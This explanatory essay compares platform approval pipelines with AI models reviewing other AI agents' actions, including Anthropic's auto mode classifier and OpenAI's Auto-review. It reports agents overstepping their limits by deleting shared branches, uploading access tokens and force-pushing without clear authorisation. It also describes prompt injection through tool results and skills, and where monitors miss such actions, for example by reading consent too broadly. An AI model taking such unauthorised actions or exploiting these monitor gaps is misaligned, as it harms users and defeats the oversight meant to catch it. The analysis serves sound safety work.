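# Automated approval on platforms and what it shows about AI overseeing AI

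## What approval pipelines and AI oversight have in common

An approval pipeline is the series of checks a submission goes through before it takes effect, and any that follow. App stores use these pipelines to decide which apps people can download, advertising systems to decide which adverts run, marketplaces to screen sellers' listings, and code repositories to screen changes to shared programs. Software does much of the reviewing. AI companies now run similar pipelines around their own systems, in which one AI model reviews what another has written or the actions it proposes.

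A developer sends Google Play, the app store for Android phones, an update to a calculator app that adds another firm's advertising library. The developer is the submitter. In other settings, the submitter may be an advertiser, a seller or an AI agent (an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files). According to Google's *Enforcement Process*, the review covers the app's title and description, the experience inside the app, any third-party code and the account's history of violations. Automated models block some violations outright. They flag a case for trained analysts when it depends on context. Escalation means passing a case to a slower, more expensive or human reviewer.

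A threshold separates these outcomes. It is the level of suspicion at which the pipeline blocks a submission. Models of this kind often give each submission a score between 0 and 1. The curriculum of the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), which represents people who police content and conduct online, gives an example with two thresholds. The system removes anything above 0.99 automatically and queues anything between 0.8 and 0.99 for a person. Under those thresholds, a calculator update that scored 0.87 would wait for an analyst, and one that scored 0.3 would go live without human review. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a design in which one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a person. With that design, a company can change what it lets through without retraining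 the model.

If the analyst rejects the update, the previous version stays in the store, and the developer receives an email with instructions for an appeal. If the analyst approves it, Google continues to scan the app after the update goes live. A later finding can lead to removal, and serious or repeated violations can end the developer's account. The analysts' verdicts then become training data for the automated models, so the models can reproduce the analysts' mistakes.

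### Approval rates and error rates

A reviewer (a person, a program or an AI model) makes a false approval when it lets a harmful submission through, and a false rejection when it blocks a harmless one. People who build detectors call the first a false negative and the second a false positive, which is easy to get backwards because "positive" here means "harmful". The catch rate, or recall, is the share of harmful submissions that the reviewer blocks, and the base rate is the share of all submissions that are harmful. The counts below are invented.

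| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 80 | 99 | 179 |
| Approved | 20 | 9,801 | 9,821 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A reviewer sees 10,000 submissions, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 80 of those and wrongly blocks 99 of the harmless ones, so it approves 98.2% of everything. That high approval rate doesn't show that the reviewer is lax, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. A reviewer that blocked 179 submissions at random would also approve 98.2%, but it would catch only about two of the harmful ones.

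If *b* is the base rate of harmful submissions, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the share of harmless submissions that the reviewer blocks, the approval rate is 1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*. When *b* is tiny, *bc* is tiny whatever the value of *c*, so the approval rate carries almost no information about the catch rate. Measuring the catch rate requires a separate test on cases already known to be harmful. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for an OpenAI system that rules on coding agents' riskier actions. The system approved 713 of 720 requests in an illustrative snapshot of internal use, and it denied 90.3% of a set of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped.

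When harm is rare, many of the blocked submissions are also harmless. In the table, 99 of the 179 blocks are mistakes. If the base rate falls to 0.1% and the reviewer stays as good, it catches 8 of 10 harmful submissions and still blocks about 100 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its blocks are right. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* made this argument about software that watches computer systems for break-ins, and showed that under reasonable assumptions the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a detector. Mistaken blocks frustrate people and erode their trust, which Meta's *False Positive Volume* gives as reasons for counting them. Automation can multiply these mistakes quickly. In March 2021, as TSPA recounts, a bug at Twitter led to suspensions of up to 12 hours for people who had tweeted the word "Memphis".

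A published rejection rate is a poor guide to the base rate of harmful apps. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that Apple rejected more than 2 million of 9.1 million submissions in 2025, over a fifth. But Apple rejects apps for any breach of its guidelines, which cover quality as well as security and privacy. A Google Play manager said in an interview by Google that only a tiny fraction of apps are harmful and that most policy violations are not malicious.

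### Why companies give the reviewing to AI

The plainest reason is volume. Meta's *How technology detects violations* makes the point that even thousands of reviewers around the world could not review everything themselves. For most kinds of violation, Meta adds, its technology finds more than 90% of the content that the company acts on before any user reports it. (This is not a catch rate. Harmful posts that nobody found do not enter the calculation.)

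AI is now adding to the work that needs review. Apple attributes a surge in app submissions to AI development tools. In software companies, the extra work is in reviewing pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that wait for review before being merged. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that AI systems quickly produce more code than people can oversee thoroughly. OpenAI's response is to have an AI model review every internal pull request. Speed makes oversight harder still, because agents can act across many systems at once and a small mistake can cascade through a workflow, as Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy*.

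More reviewers could in principle handle the volume. But people cannot always tell whether the work they review is good, and hiring more of them does not fix this harder problem. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) starts from this limit. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train AI models, relies on people's judgements of model output, so it can be no better than those judgements. Even experts struggle to judge such output. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz recalls dismissing the model's comments on code Trębacz had written and discovering only after an hour of investigation that the model was right.

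### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep supervision reliable as the supervised AI becomes more capable than its supervisor. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) defines it more narrowly, as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. Other researchers also include supervision by people with AI assistance.

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge decides from the transcript. Each debater is meant to expose the flaws in the other's case, including flaws the judge would have missed.

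AI critics are models that describe the problems they find in another model's work to help a person judge it. McAleese and colleagues trained such critics for code. OpenAI's later code reviewer drew on that research and could also access the whole codebase and run code.

Weak supervisors can also train stronger models, an approach usually called weak-to-strong generalisation. The supervisor labels examples, and the stronger model learns from the labels. Researchers hope the stronger model will learn what the supervisor was aiming at without copying its mistakes.

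A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities of success multiply. If three steps each succeed 90% of the time, all three succeed about 73% of the time.

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes monitoring in which a separate model reads transcripts of AI agents' actions afterwards and flags suspicious activity for human reviewers. OpenAI's Auto-review decides whether to approve an action before the agent takes it.

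Monitors and critics are the forms of AI oversight most similar to platform review. A monitor that approves or blocks actions before they happen works like the automated check on the calculator app, and one that reads transcripts afterwards works like the later scans. Weak-to-strong training is less similar because nobody submits anything for approval, but its supervisor still makes false approvals and false rejections, and the stronger model trains on those errors.

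### How far the comparison holds

Platforms have years of experience with automated review that people benefit from evading. AI oversight has a much shorter record, much of it from experiments. If a type of check keeps failing on platforms for a reason that isn't specific to apps or adverts, there is reason to expect the same failure when one AI system supervises another. This inference depends on the reason also applying to AI oversight, which several differences make less certain.

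The most obvious difference is who submits the work. Submitters on platforms are mostly outside people and firms with their own money at stake, and a platform can ban them but cannot retrain them. An AI company has large advantages because it can retrain its agent, test it many times before using it and, with some models, monitor the reasoning it writes out as it works. But OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are the same underlying model, as Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge, whereas no app store lets applicants review their own apps.

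Platforms also have evidence that AI overseers may lack. Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative AI team, recounts how moderators came to rely on behaviour more than content, because people quickly learned to disguise the content. A misinformation detector might largely ignore what a post said and track how fast and in what pattern people reshared it. A private conversation between one user and one chatbot has no resharing to track. Agents leave records of their actions, so their overseers probably lose less evidence, but a monitor that reads one transcript at a time should not be assumed to match the catch rate a platform achieved with network data.

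A trained moderator who examines a scam app closely can often recognise it as a scam. Scalable oversight is meant for cases where close examination is not enough for the reviewer to recognise harm. Evidence from platforms is therefore more directly relevant to the problem of reviewers having too much to check than to the problem of their being unable to recognise harm.

Finally, according to text from about 2022 in TSPA's curriculum, companies usually rely less on automation for appeals and quality checks, because these act as a safety net and automating them makes serious problems more likely to go unnoticed. Several forms of scalable oversight would automate the equivalent checks on AI.

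Approval pipelines most resemble AI oversight in code review. AI agents increasingly submit the pull requests, other models often review them, and Trębacz presents code review as scalable oversight in practice.

### Earlier calls to learn from platforms

Others have already suggested that AI safety should learn from trust and safety. The World Economic Forum (2024), drawing on a trust and safety conference and its own meetings of practitioners, warned that AI teams working on datasets might not know the established protocols for handling illegal content, and that machine learning engineers may lack experience of making policy. In a *Scaling Laws* podcast discussion (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025), David Sullivan, who heads an industry body, the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, said that separate groups within AI companies work on catastrophic risks, on bias and accountability, and on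 trust and safety, and that they do not talk to each other enough.

Ravi Iyer, who used to work on moderation at Meta, argued in the same discussion that AI will cure inconsistency but not bias, because someone still has to decide where the line is. Consistency helps submitters who want to know the rules. But a reviewer that treats like cases alike will also repeat its mistakes, as happened with the people who tweeted about Memphis.

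Vykhrest (2025) makes the most general version of the argument in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*. Vykhrest, who has worked on safety at TikTok, thinks AI developers could learn in much less time what platforms learned over two decades, and draws five lessons: bring varied expertise into safety teams, design for safety from the start, be transparent, prepare for unintended consequences and involve the communities affected. These lessons are all about how a company organises itself and don't address how automated reviewers fail.

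Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, are more specific about appeals. They want users to be able to object to what a chatbot tells them, get a reply and, in cases of severe harm, reach a human. They concede that moderation deals mainly with what users post, while disputes about chatbots concern what the company's own product tells the user. Both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, so they have a stake in the outside oversight they praise Meta for accepting.

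Forum AI's essay draws the opposite lesson from the same history. It argues that the industry spent fifteen years on the wrong question, whether a post should stay up or come down, and that AI companies should put most of their effort into training models to behave well. In its view, an output filter should catch only rare failures, and one that catches many is a sign that something earlier has broken. (Forum AI sells evaluations of model behaviour, which it places mostly in the training layer.) The argument is reasonable for chatbots, where an answer can be better or worse in many ways. It is weaker for agents, because when an agent asks to delete a database, somebody or something has to answer yes or no before the command runs.

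## How apps, adverts, listings and code changes are approved

The approval processes for apps, adverts, listings and code differ most in what the reviewer can inspect before deciding and in how fully a mistaken approval can be undone.

### App stores

Developers submit each finished app to Apple for review with its store listing, and each update is reviewed too. According to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025, about 175,000 a week, and rejected 2,093,244 of them, or 23%. Submissions outnumber the roughly 2.2 million apps in the store because many are updates or repeat attempts to get the same app approved. Apple reported in May 2026 that over 1.2 million of the rejections were of new apps and nearly 800,000 were of updates.

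Apple cited its performance rules, which cover crashes and unfinished apps among other things, in 1,354,418 cases. It cited its legal rules, which include privacy, in 495,673 cases and its safety rules in only 151,159. These counts overlap because one submission can break several rules. Apple approved 387,087 submissions after first rejecting them, so some rejections work as requests for repairs.

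Apple's software compares apps with one another, looks for malicious patterns and flags suspicious changes in updates. Human reviewers then concentrate on the cases that seem to need them. Apple does not say in either of its two accounts what share of submissions a person examines. In July 2026 it was telling developers by email that it reviews half of apps within 24 hours and over 90% within 48, according to *App Stuck Waiting Review (routine update)* (2026), a post on Apple's developer forum by a developer whose own update had been waiting for six days.

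Apple can withdraw an approval. It removed 166,899 apps in 2025, citing fraud for 90,608 of them. Most of the others were outdated. It also closed 193,035 developer accounts, nearly all for fraud. Developers can appeal, but they seldom win. Apple received 26,305 appeals against app removals and restored 423 apps, or 1.6%. Appeals against account closures succeeded 4.9% of the time. Apple says most of the appealed cases involve fraud or illegality. That is plausible, but the success rates would also be low if the people who hear appeals tended to confirm the first reviewer's decision.

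Google Play runs over 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes, according to Google. The number is a poor measure of how thorough the review is, since a trivial check counts as much as a demanding one. Before the developer submits an app, Android Studio, Google's tool for writing Android apps, points out likely policy problems as the developer works, and later pre-review checks catch common reasons for rejection, such as a broken link to a privacy policy. In 2025 Google added generative AI models to the review itself to help its human reviewers find complex malicious patterns faster.

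When Google changes its rules, its scans of apps already in the store also help it find those that no longer comply. Google Play Protect, Android's built-in malware scanner, checks the apps installed on a phone, whether they came from Google's store or elsewhere. These checks matter because removing an app from a store does not by itself remove the copies people have already downloaded.

The heaviest sanction is a ban, which Google imposed on more than 80,000 developer accounts in 2025. Google verifies developers' identities because a ban achieves little if the developer can return under another name. It also announced plans to extend verification to Android developers who distribute their apps outside its store.

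### Adverts

An advertiser submits an advert with its targeting and a link to a web page. Meta may check all of these and the advertiser's account, according to its *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*. Meta's review is mostly automated. It starts before the advert runs and typically finishes within 24 hours. Google also reviews the keywords that an advertiser wants to appear beside. Its review usually takes no more than one business day, according to *About the ad review process*.

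Google has largely removed the wait for Responsive Search Ads, which are text adverts it assembles from headlines and descriptions supplied by the advertiser. Google's *Faster ad creation with Real-Time Policy Reviews* describes software that points out editorial mistakes as the advertiser types and gives a policy decision when the advertiser presses save. If the software finds no problem, the advert can start running almost immediately. That is too fast for a person to take part in the approval, so people have to apply their judgement earlier, through the rules and the training data, or later, through checks on adverts that are already running.

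Human reviewers still check some adverts. Google divides advert review between software and trained staff, as it does on Google Play, according to its *What happens if you violate our policies*. Meta uses manual review "in some instances". In a 2021 statement quoted by Social Media Today, Facebook said it relied more heavily on people when an advertiser asked for another review than for the first review, but was looking for ways to automate those cases too.

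Meta has since moved further in that direction in enforcing its general content rules, which also apply to adverts. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a new AI system takes over only after it has consistently outperformed the existing one in all of Meta's tests. People still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. The testing requirement is sensible, but its value depends on whether the tests include violations that both systems would miss.

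#### What triggers a second review

At Google, any change to an advert or its components restarts the review. Meta is more selective. The list in Meta's *Best Practices* (2024), a guide for developers, has three groups:

- Changes to the picture, text, link, video or targeting trigger a review.
- Changes to the optimisation goal (the result that Meta's delivery system aims for) or the billing event (the action for which the advertiser pays) may trigger one.
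- Changes to the bid, budget or schedule have no effect on the review status.

A bigger budget usually means that more people see an advert, so the harm from a false approval can grow without any new submission. Reviewing an unchanged advert every time its budget changed would be wasteful, but both companies reserve the right to review it again at any time, which covers this case if something prompts them to do so.

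User reports are one such prompt. Google acted on more than four times as many reports in 2025 as in 2024, according to its *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*. It blocked or removed over 8.3 billion adverts in 2025, about 23 million a day, which helps explain why people review so few of them. Google says its systems caught over 99% of policy-violating adverts before they ran, but this figure, like Meta's similar one, is not a catch rate.

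#### Sanctions for advertisers

A rejected advert cannot run until the advertiser fixes it or wins a review. Meta and Google can also act against the advertiser's account. Meta may bar the account from advertising on any Meta service. Google's *About enforcement procedures for repeat violations* sets out escalating penalties for repeated breaches of certain policies. The first breach does not count as a strike. The first strike puts the account on hold for three days, the second puts it on hold for seven days, and the third leads to suspension.

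Google suspends an advertiser's account immediately and without warning for what it calls egregious violations. The suspension extends to related accounts, such as those that share a payment method, and to any that the advertiser opens later. Google suspended 24.9 million accounts in 2025. A mistaken suspension costs an honest business far more than the rejection of one advert. Google reports that it cut incorrect suspensions by 80% in 2025 but doesn't say how many remained.

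### Marketplaces and add-on stores

Amazon reviews sellers before it reviews their products. Applicants provide government identity documents, business credentials, bank statements and proof of address. Software looks for forged documents and checks whether the applicant matches the photograph, and expert staff also take part. Amazon's *Trustworthy Shopping Experience Report* (2026) explains that one check at registration is not enough because fraudsters pay real people to open accounts with their own identities, and the accounts later pass to somebody else. Amazon therefore keeps monitoring sellers and may ask them to prove their identity again after unusual activity.

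Before a listing goes live on Amazon, AI models check its text, logos and images for trademark and copyright infringement. Amazon's software also scans billions of attempted changes to product pages every day. For products with greater safety risks, Amazon may ask for test results or supply chain documents.

An app reviewer can examine the software that users will download, but a marketplace listing only describes a product, and the goods in the box may be different. Amazon narrows this gap by accepting test results directly from accredited safety laboratories and by photographing goods in its warehouses. One system photographs all six sides of a product and checks that safety warnings are legible and in the right language. Another compares items with catalogue images before Amazon ships them. Goods that sellers ship from their own premises don't pass these cameras.

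After approval, Amazon relies on complaints, returns and, more recently, AI agents that search the store for products that earlier checks missed. Each seller has an account health score, which falls with policy violations and rises as the seller resolves them and fulfils orders. Amazon suspends a seller whose score drops below a threshold, or who commits a single critical violation such as selling a confirmed counterfeit.

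Taking down the listing for a dangerous charger does not recover the ones already sold. In 2025 Amazon contacted millions of customers directly with safety information about products they had bought. It also seized more than 15 million counterfeit products worldwide that year.

#### Browser extensions

Stores for software add-ons have more control over what they have already distributed. The Chrome Web Store offers extensions, small programs that add functions to Google's Chrome browser and can sometimes read everything a person does on the web. Every extension is checked by software. Google's *Check on your review status* explains that a person also reviews some, particularly those that request sensitive permissions. Google may also look more closely at new developers, new extensions and large code changes, according to its *Chrome Web Store review process*. Most reviews take a few days,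 but some take weeks.

Google reviews published extensions again from time to time. It may also do so after a user complaint, or when a new version contains a violation that the published version might share. The response depends on severity:

| Finding in a published extension | What Google does |
|---|---|
| Minor violation | Warns the developer, who typically has 7 to 30 days to fix it |
| More serious violation | Removes the extension from the store at once; after several weeks without a fix, disables it in users' browsers, though users can turn it back on |
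| Malware or another extreme violation | Removes it without notifying the developer and disables it permanently on every user's device |

Google can switch off an extension remotely, so a false approval is easier to reverse than it is for physical goods, but Google cannot recover passwords the extension has already stolen.

Bay (2026), in *Chrome Web Store updates*, reported that a significant increase in submissions had lengthened the store's reviews. Google responded partly by adding an automatic pre-submission test of whether an extension installs properly, and by changing how it prioritises reviews. It also set a default limit of two published extensions per account, which developers can ask to raise. Most platforms try to review faster when submissions increase, and such a limit is one of the few measures that reduce submissions instead.

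#### Skills for AI agents

ClawHub is a store for skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what the AI agent OpenClaw can do. Its approval pipeline has almost no human review. A malicious skill is dangerous because it runs with the agent's access to the user's tools and data. Since February 2026 the store has scanned every skill with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026).

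The store first computes a fingerprint of the skill's files, which changes if any file changes. If VirusTotal has already analysed an identical package, it returns the earlier verdict. Otherwise a language model reads the whole package and summarises what the code does, which may differ from the skill's description. The store approves a "benign" skill automatically, leaves a "suspicious" one available with a warning and blocks downloads of a "malicious" one. It rescans every active skill daily. A person gets involved when a publisher writes in to dispute a verdict.

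OpenClaw acknowledges that this review can miss a skill that misleads an agent with instructions in ordinary language, because those instructions will not match any virus signature. It also acknowledges that a new skill may be available briefly before the verdict arrives, because the scan runs separately from publication.

### Code merges

The reviewer of a pull request sees which lines the programmer added or removed and can read the surrounding code. Before a person looks at the change, an automated system usually builds the program and runs the project's tests, small programs that check whether the software still behaves as expected. A failed test can block the merge, but passing shows only that the change did not break anything the tests cover.

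Many projects also require approval from one or more people, sometimes including the owners of the affected files. Once the tests have passed and the required people have approved, a merge bot can merge the change automatically. The bot checks only that these conditions are met, so it can merge a faulty change if the tests and reviewers miss the fault.

AI reviewers work alongside tests and human reviewers. Some can only leave comments, while others, such as the one described in Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), can approve or block changes. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, built it because engineers often waited hours for a first review. In an earlier experiment, the company simply gave a model the changes and asked it to find bugs, but the model produced vague suggestions and reported errors that did not exist.

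#### How Cloudflare's reviewer reaches a decision

The system first removes files that would distract the reviewers, such as most automatically generated code. It then assigns reviewers based on the pull request's size and sensitivity. A change of up to 10 lines goes to one general reviewer and a coordinator. Changes of up to 100 lines go to a few more reviewers, and larger ones go to all the specialists. Any change to security-sensitive files, such as login code, gets the full review even if it is only one line long.

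Up to seven specialists then work in parallel. They cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, compliance with Cloudflare's engineering rules and whether the project's instructions for AI agents are up to date. Each is told what to report and what to ignore. The security reviewer, for instance, is told to leave out theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Cloudflare found these exclusions especially valuable, because developers soon learn to ignore a reviewer that raises too many speculative warnings. However, they may lead a specialist to dismiss an unlikely problem that turns out to be real.

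Specialists label each finding as critical, a warning or a suggestion. A coordinator, which runs on a more capable model, merges duplicates, drops findings that seem wrong or trivial, and can read the source code when it is unsure. It then applies a fixed rule. Suggestions and isolated warnings do not prevent approval. The coordinator withdraws any approval it gave earlier if several warnings together suggest a risk, and it blocks the merge if there is a critical finding. Cloudflare designed the rule to favour approval.

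A human reviewer can override the system by commenting "break glass", which forces an approval whatever the AI found. This is useful for an urgent repair or when the AI provider is down. When the developer adds new changes, the system reviews the pull request again with access to its earlier findings. The developer can close a finding by replying "won't fix". This relies on the developer's good faith, which is reasonable among colleagues but would be hard to justify for strangers submitting apps.

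#### What the published figures cover

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 pull requests. Half of the reviews finished within 3 minutes and 39 seconds. The average cost was $1.19, ranging from $0.20 for the smallest changes to $1.68 for full reviews. People used the override on 288 pull requests, or 0.6%.

Cloudflare counts 159,103 findings, about 1.2 per review, but its breakdown by specialist reviewer adds up to 145,207, of which 7,425 were critical. The company writes that the security reviewer had the highest proportion of critical findings, at 4%, but in the same breakdown 8.6% of the code quality reviewer's findings were critical.

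These figures show that AI review can be quick and cheap enough to run several times on every change, but they don't show what share of bugs it catches or whether it finds the serious ones. Few overrides could mean that engineers agreed with the blocks, but also that the system seldom blocked anything or that engineers found it easier to close a finding with a reply. Cloudflare does not regard the system as a replacement for human review. It reports that the AI reviewers struggle with subtle timing bugs, the reasons behind a system's design, and effects on other systems that depend on the changed code.

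If a bad change gets through, the team can usually restore the earlier version, though this does not undo an outage or recover leaked data. The programmer rarely faces a formal sanction. An open-source project can block a malicious contributor, but inside a company, a programmer whose pull request is rejected usually has to revise it.

### Differences between the pipelines

When a company approves a faulty change to its own code, it bears many of the consequences itself, including repairs, outages and lost customers. When an app store, advertising system or marketplace approves something harmful, more of the harm falls on people who had no part in the review. These platforms therefore have a weaker direct incentive to avoid false approvals, although regulation and the risk to their reputation partly compensate for this.

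| | Volume | Speed | Human share | Reversibility | Who bears the cost of a false approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App stores | Apple: 9.1 million submissions in 2025 | Apple: over 90% within 48 hours | Apple gives no figure; people concentrate on difficult cases | Store can remove the app, but not undo theft or fraud | Mainly users |
| Adverts | Google: over 8.3 billion adverts blocked or removed in 2025 | Seconds to about a day | Small; mostly cases that need context | Platform can stop the advert, but people have already seen it | Mainly people who respond to the advert |
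| Marketplaces | Amazon: billions of attempted page changes a day | Amazon: infringement checks before a listing goes live | Experts help verify sellers; software scans listings | Listing comes down quickly; goods need a recall | Buyers and the owners of copied brands |
| Code merges | Cloudflare: 48,095 pull requests in a month | Median AI review under 4 minutes | People still review code and can override the AI | Team can restore old code, but not undo an outage or leak | The company and its customers |

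## How one AI approves another AI's actions

A reviewer can stop a pull request before it takes effect. But a coding agent also runs commands while it is still working on the change, and some of these immediately delete files, send data to outsiders or alter a live database. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can stop and ask the user before such actions. Both companies found that users who face constant requests tend to approve them without much thought or switch them off. In 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode and OpenAI introduced Auto-review, in which a second AI model answers these requests instead of the user.

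### Anthropic's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, lists incidents in which the company's own agents deleted branches from a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change a production database. Anthropic calls an agent overeager when it takes a step the user did not authorise while working towards what the user asked for. Such steps are difficult to catch because they look like ordinary problem-solving.

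An agent may also take a dangerous action because it misjudges what a command will affect, because text planted in a file or web page redirects it (prompt injection), or because the model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic said it did not currently see the last of these in practice. It tuned its reviewer for overeager actions and honest mistakes because it had real examples of those.

#### Which actions get a review

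Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

- **No possible change.** Claude Code immediately allows tools that only read or search, along with actions that the user has chosen always to allow. It suspends the broadest of these standing permissions while auto mode is on.
- **Edits inside the project.** These also go ahead without review, because version control lets the user inspect and undo them.
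- **Everything else.** A model that Anthropic calls the classifier reviews shell commands, web requests, changes to files elsewhere on the computer and the creation of subagents, which are further agents that take on part of the work.

In March the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A fast filter first answered only yes or no, without reasoning, and was instructed to err on the side of blocking. Actions that passed the filter ran. If the filter flagged an action, the same model received the same material again, reasoned about it step by step and made the final decision. Most actions passed the filter, so only a small share needed step-by-step reasoning.

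The classifier works from written rules. The March version had more than twenty reasons to block an action, such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, weakening security or skipping a safety check on shared systems. The classifier is instructed to judge what an action would do, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, for example, the classifier has to assess the script's contents. It then checks whether any exceptions apply and whether the user authorised the action.

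The classifier is meant to interpret a user's authorisation narrowly. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent chose the job with the most similar name. That job could have belonged to somebody else, so the classifier should block the cancellation.

#### What the classifier receives

The March classifier received the user's messages and the agent's actions. Claude Code removed the agent's explanations, because an agent might argue persuasively but wrongly that the user had already approved something. It also removed the results from the agent's tools, because hostile instructions usually enter through web pages and files.

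Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. When the classifier also received the explanations and tool results, it did worse on the test of overeager actions. When it received only the actions, it made the fewest false approvals but blocked things that users had clearly requested.

Because the classifier does not see tool results, it cannot determine whether an agent trying to cancel job "abc123" found that name in a list or made it up. The agent still reads any hostile text in those results, so a separate probe scans them before they reach the agent and adds a warning to anything suspicious. To succeed, an injected instruction has to get past the probe and then lead the agent to an action that the classifier classifies as both safe and in line with the user's request.

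#### Subagents and repeated refusals

When the main agent delegates a task, its instruction takes the place of the user's message in the subagent's transcript, so anything it delegates would look authorised. To prevent this, the classifier reviews the task before the subagent starts and can refuse it. It reviews the subagent's actions again at the end, in case the subagent read something hostile. If the classifier finds a problem at that point, it only adds a warning to the results, so the protection depends on the main agent acting on it.

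The agent receives the reason for each refusal, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. It can therefore usually recover from a false rejection with one retry. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the March version stopped and asked the user. If no user was present, it ended the run.

#### Results by stage

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions. One contained 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code, and another contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it should not go.

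| | False rejections: 10,000 real actions | False approvals: 52 real overeager actions | False approvals: 1,000 synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look reviews only the actions that the filter has flagged, so it can release those but can't catch any that the filter missed. According to the table, it released about 95% of the harmless actions that the filter had flagged and about 11% of the overeager ones. Releasing the harmless actions makes auto mode far less disruptive, but the overeager actions it released account for more than half of the false approvals in the overeager set.

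The 17% estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. (The filter's 6.6% is not a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic presumably averaged several runs.) The cases also include only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards. They leave out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also find harder to detect. The number of harmful actions that get through in practice also depends on how often agents attempt them.

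In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might then try a force push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The classifier would identify the force push as dangerous but treat the request to clean up as permission for it. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for later, similar actions. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix that was worth its drawbacks.

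This pattern fits the results by stage. The fast filter decides without reasoning, while the second stage can consider what the user might have meant and wrongly approve an action as a result. Anthropic did not report how many of the consent errors arose at each stage, so this explanation is a guess.

Anthropic considers 17% a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action. It advised against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

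### Later versions of auto mode

Auto mode was optional at first. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would become the default on most paid plans. According to Anthropic's documentation, by November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, and the default classifier model was Claude Sonnet 5. Neither source gives a newer figure than the 17%, which describes the March version.

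Anthropic now divides its blocking rules into hard rules, which a user's consent cannot override, and soft rules, which it can. The built-in hard rule covers sending data out without authorisation. To override a soft rule, the user must describe the exact action. For a force push, this includes naming the branch, so "you can force-push" is not enough. These rules are clearer than "the user authorised it", but a model still has to interpret them, and the published tests do not isolate their effect on misses involving consent.

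The classifier also receives more evidence than it did in March. Claude Code checks for unsaved work before running a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier can also read the project's standing instructions to the agent. The list of what it receives still doesn't include the agent's explanations.

Other rules have been loosened or tightened. The March version blocked the agent from sending changes directly to a project's main branch. The November version allows this by default, subject to checks on the content, but blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved. The limit on refusals is now weaker in sessions with no user present. When the agent reaches it, the blocked action does not run, but the agent keeps working.

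#### Tests of the later versions

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. The classifier's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Apollo had withheld some attacks so that Anthropic could not tune the classifier to them. The new version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had seen. But Apollo's attacks were deliberately malicious, so the 7% cannot replace the 17% for overeager actions.

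Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is encouraging, but people chose which mode to work in, and they may have chosen differently for riskier tasks. In a separate study of 1,053 paid testers, people and auto mode faced the same dangerous commands, and auto mode also did better.

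### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex works inside a sandbox, which restricts its network access and the files it can change. In the default setting described in April 2026, it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands. It needs approval for anything beyond these limits. Auto-review sends the approval request to a separate Codex agent, which considers the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effect of the action.

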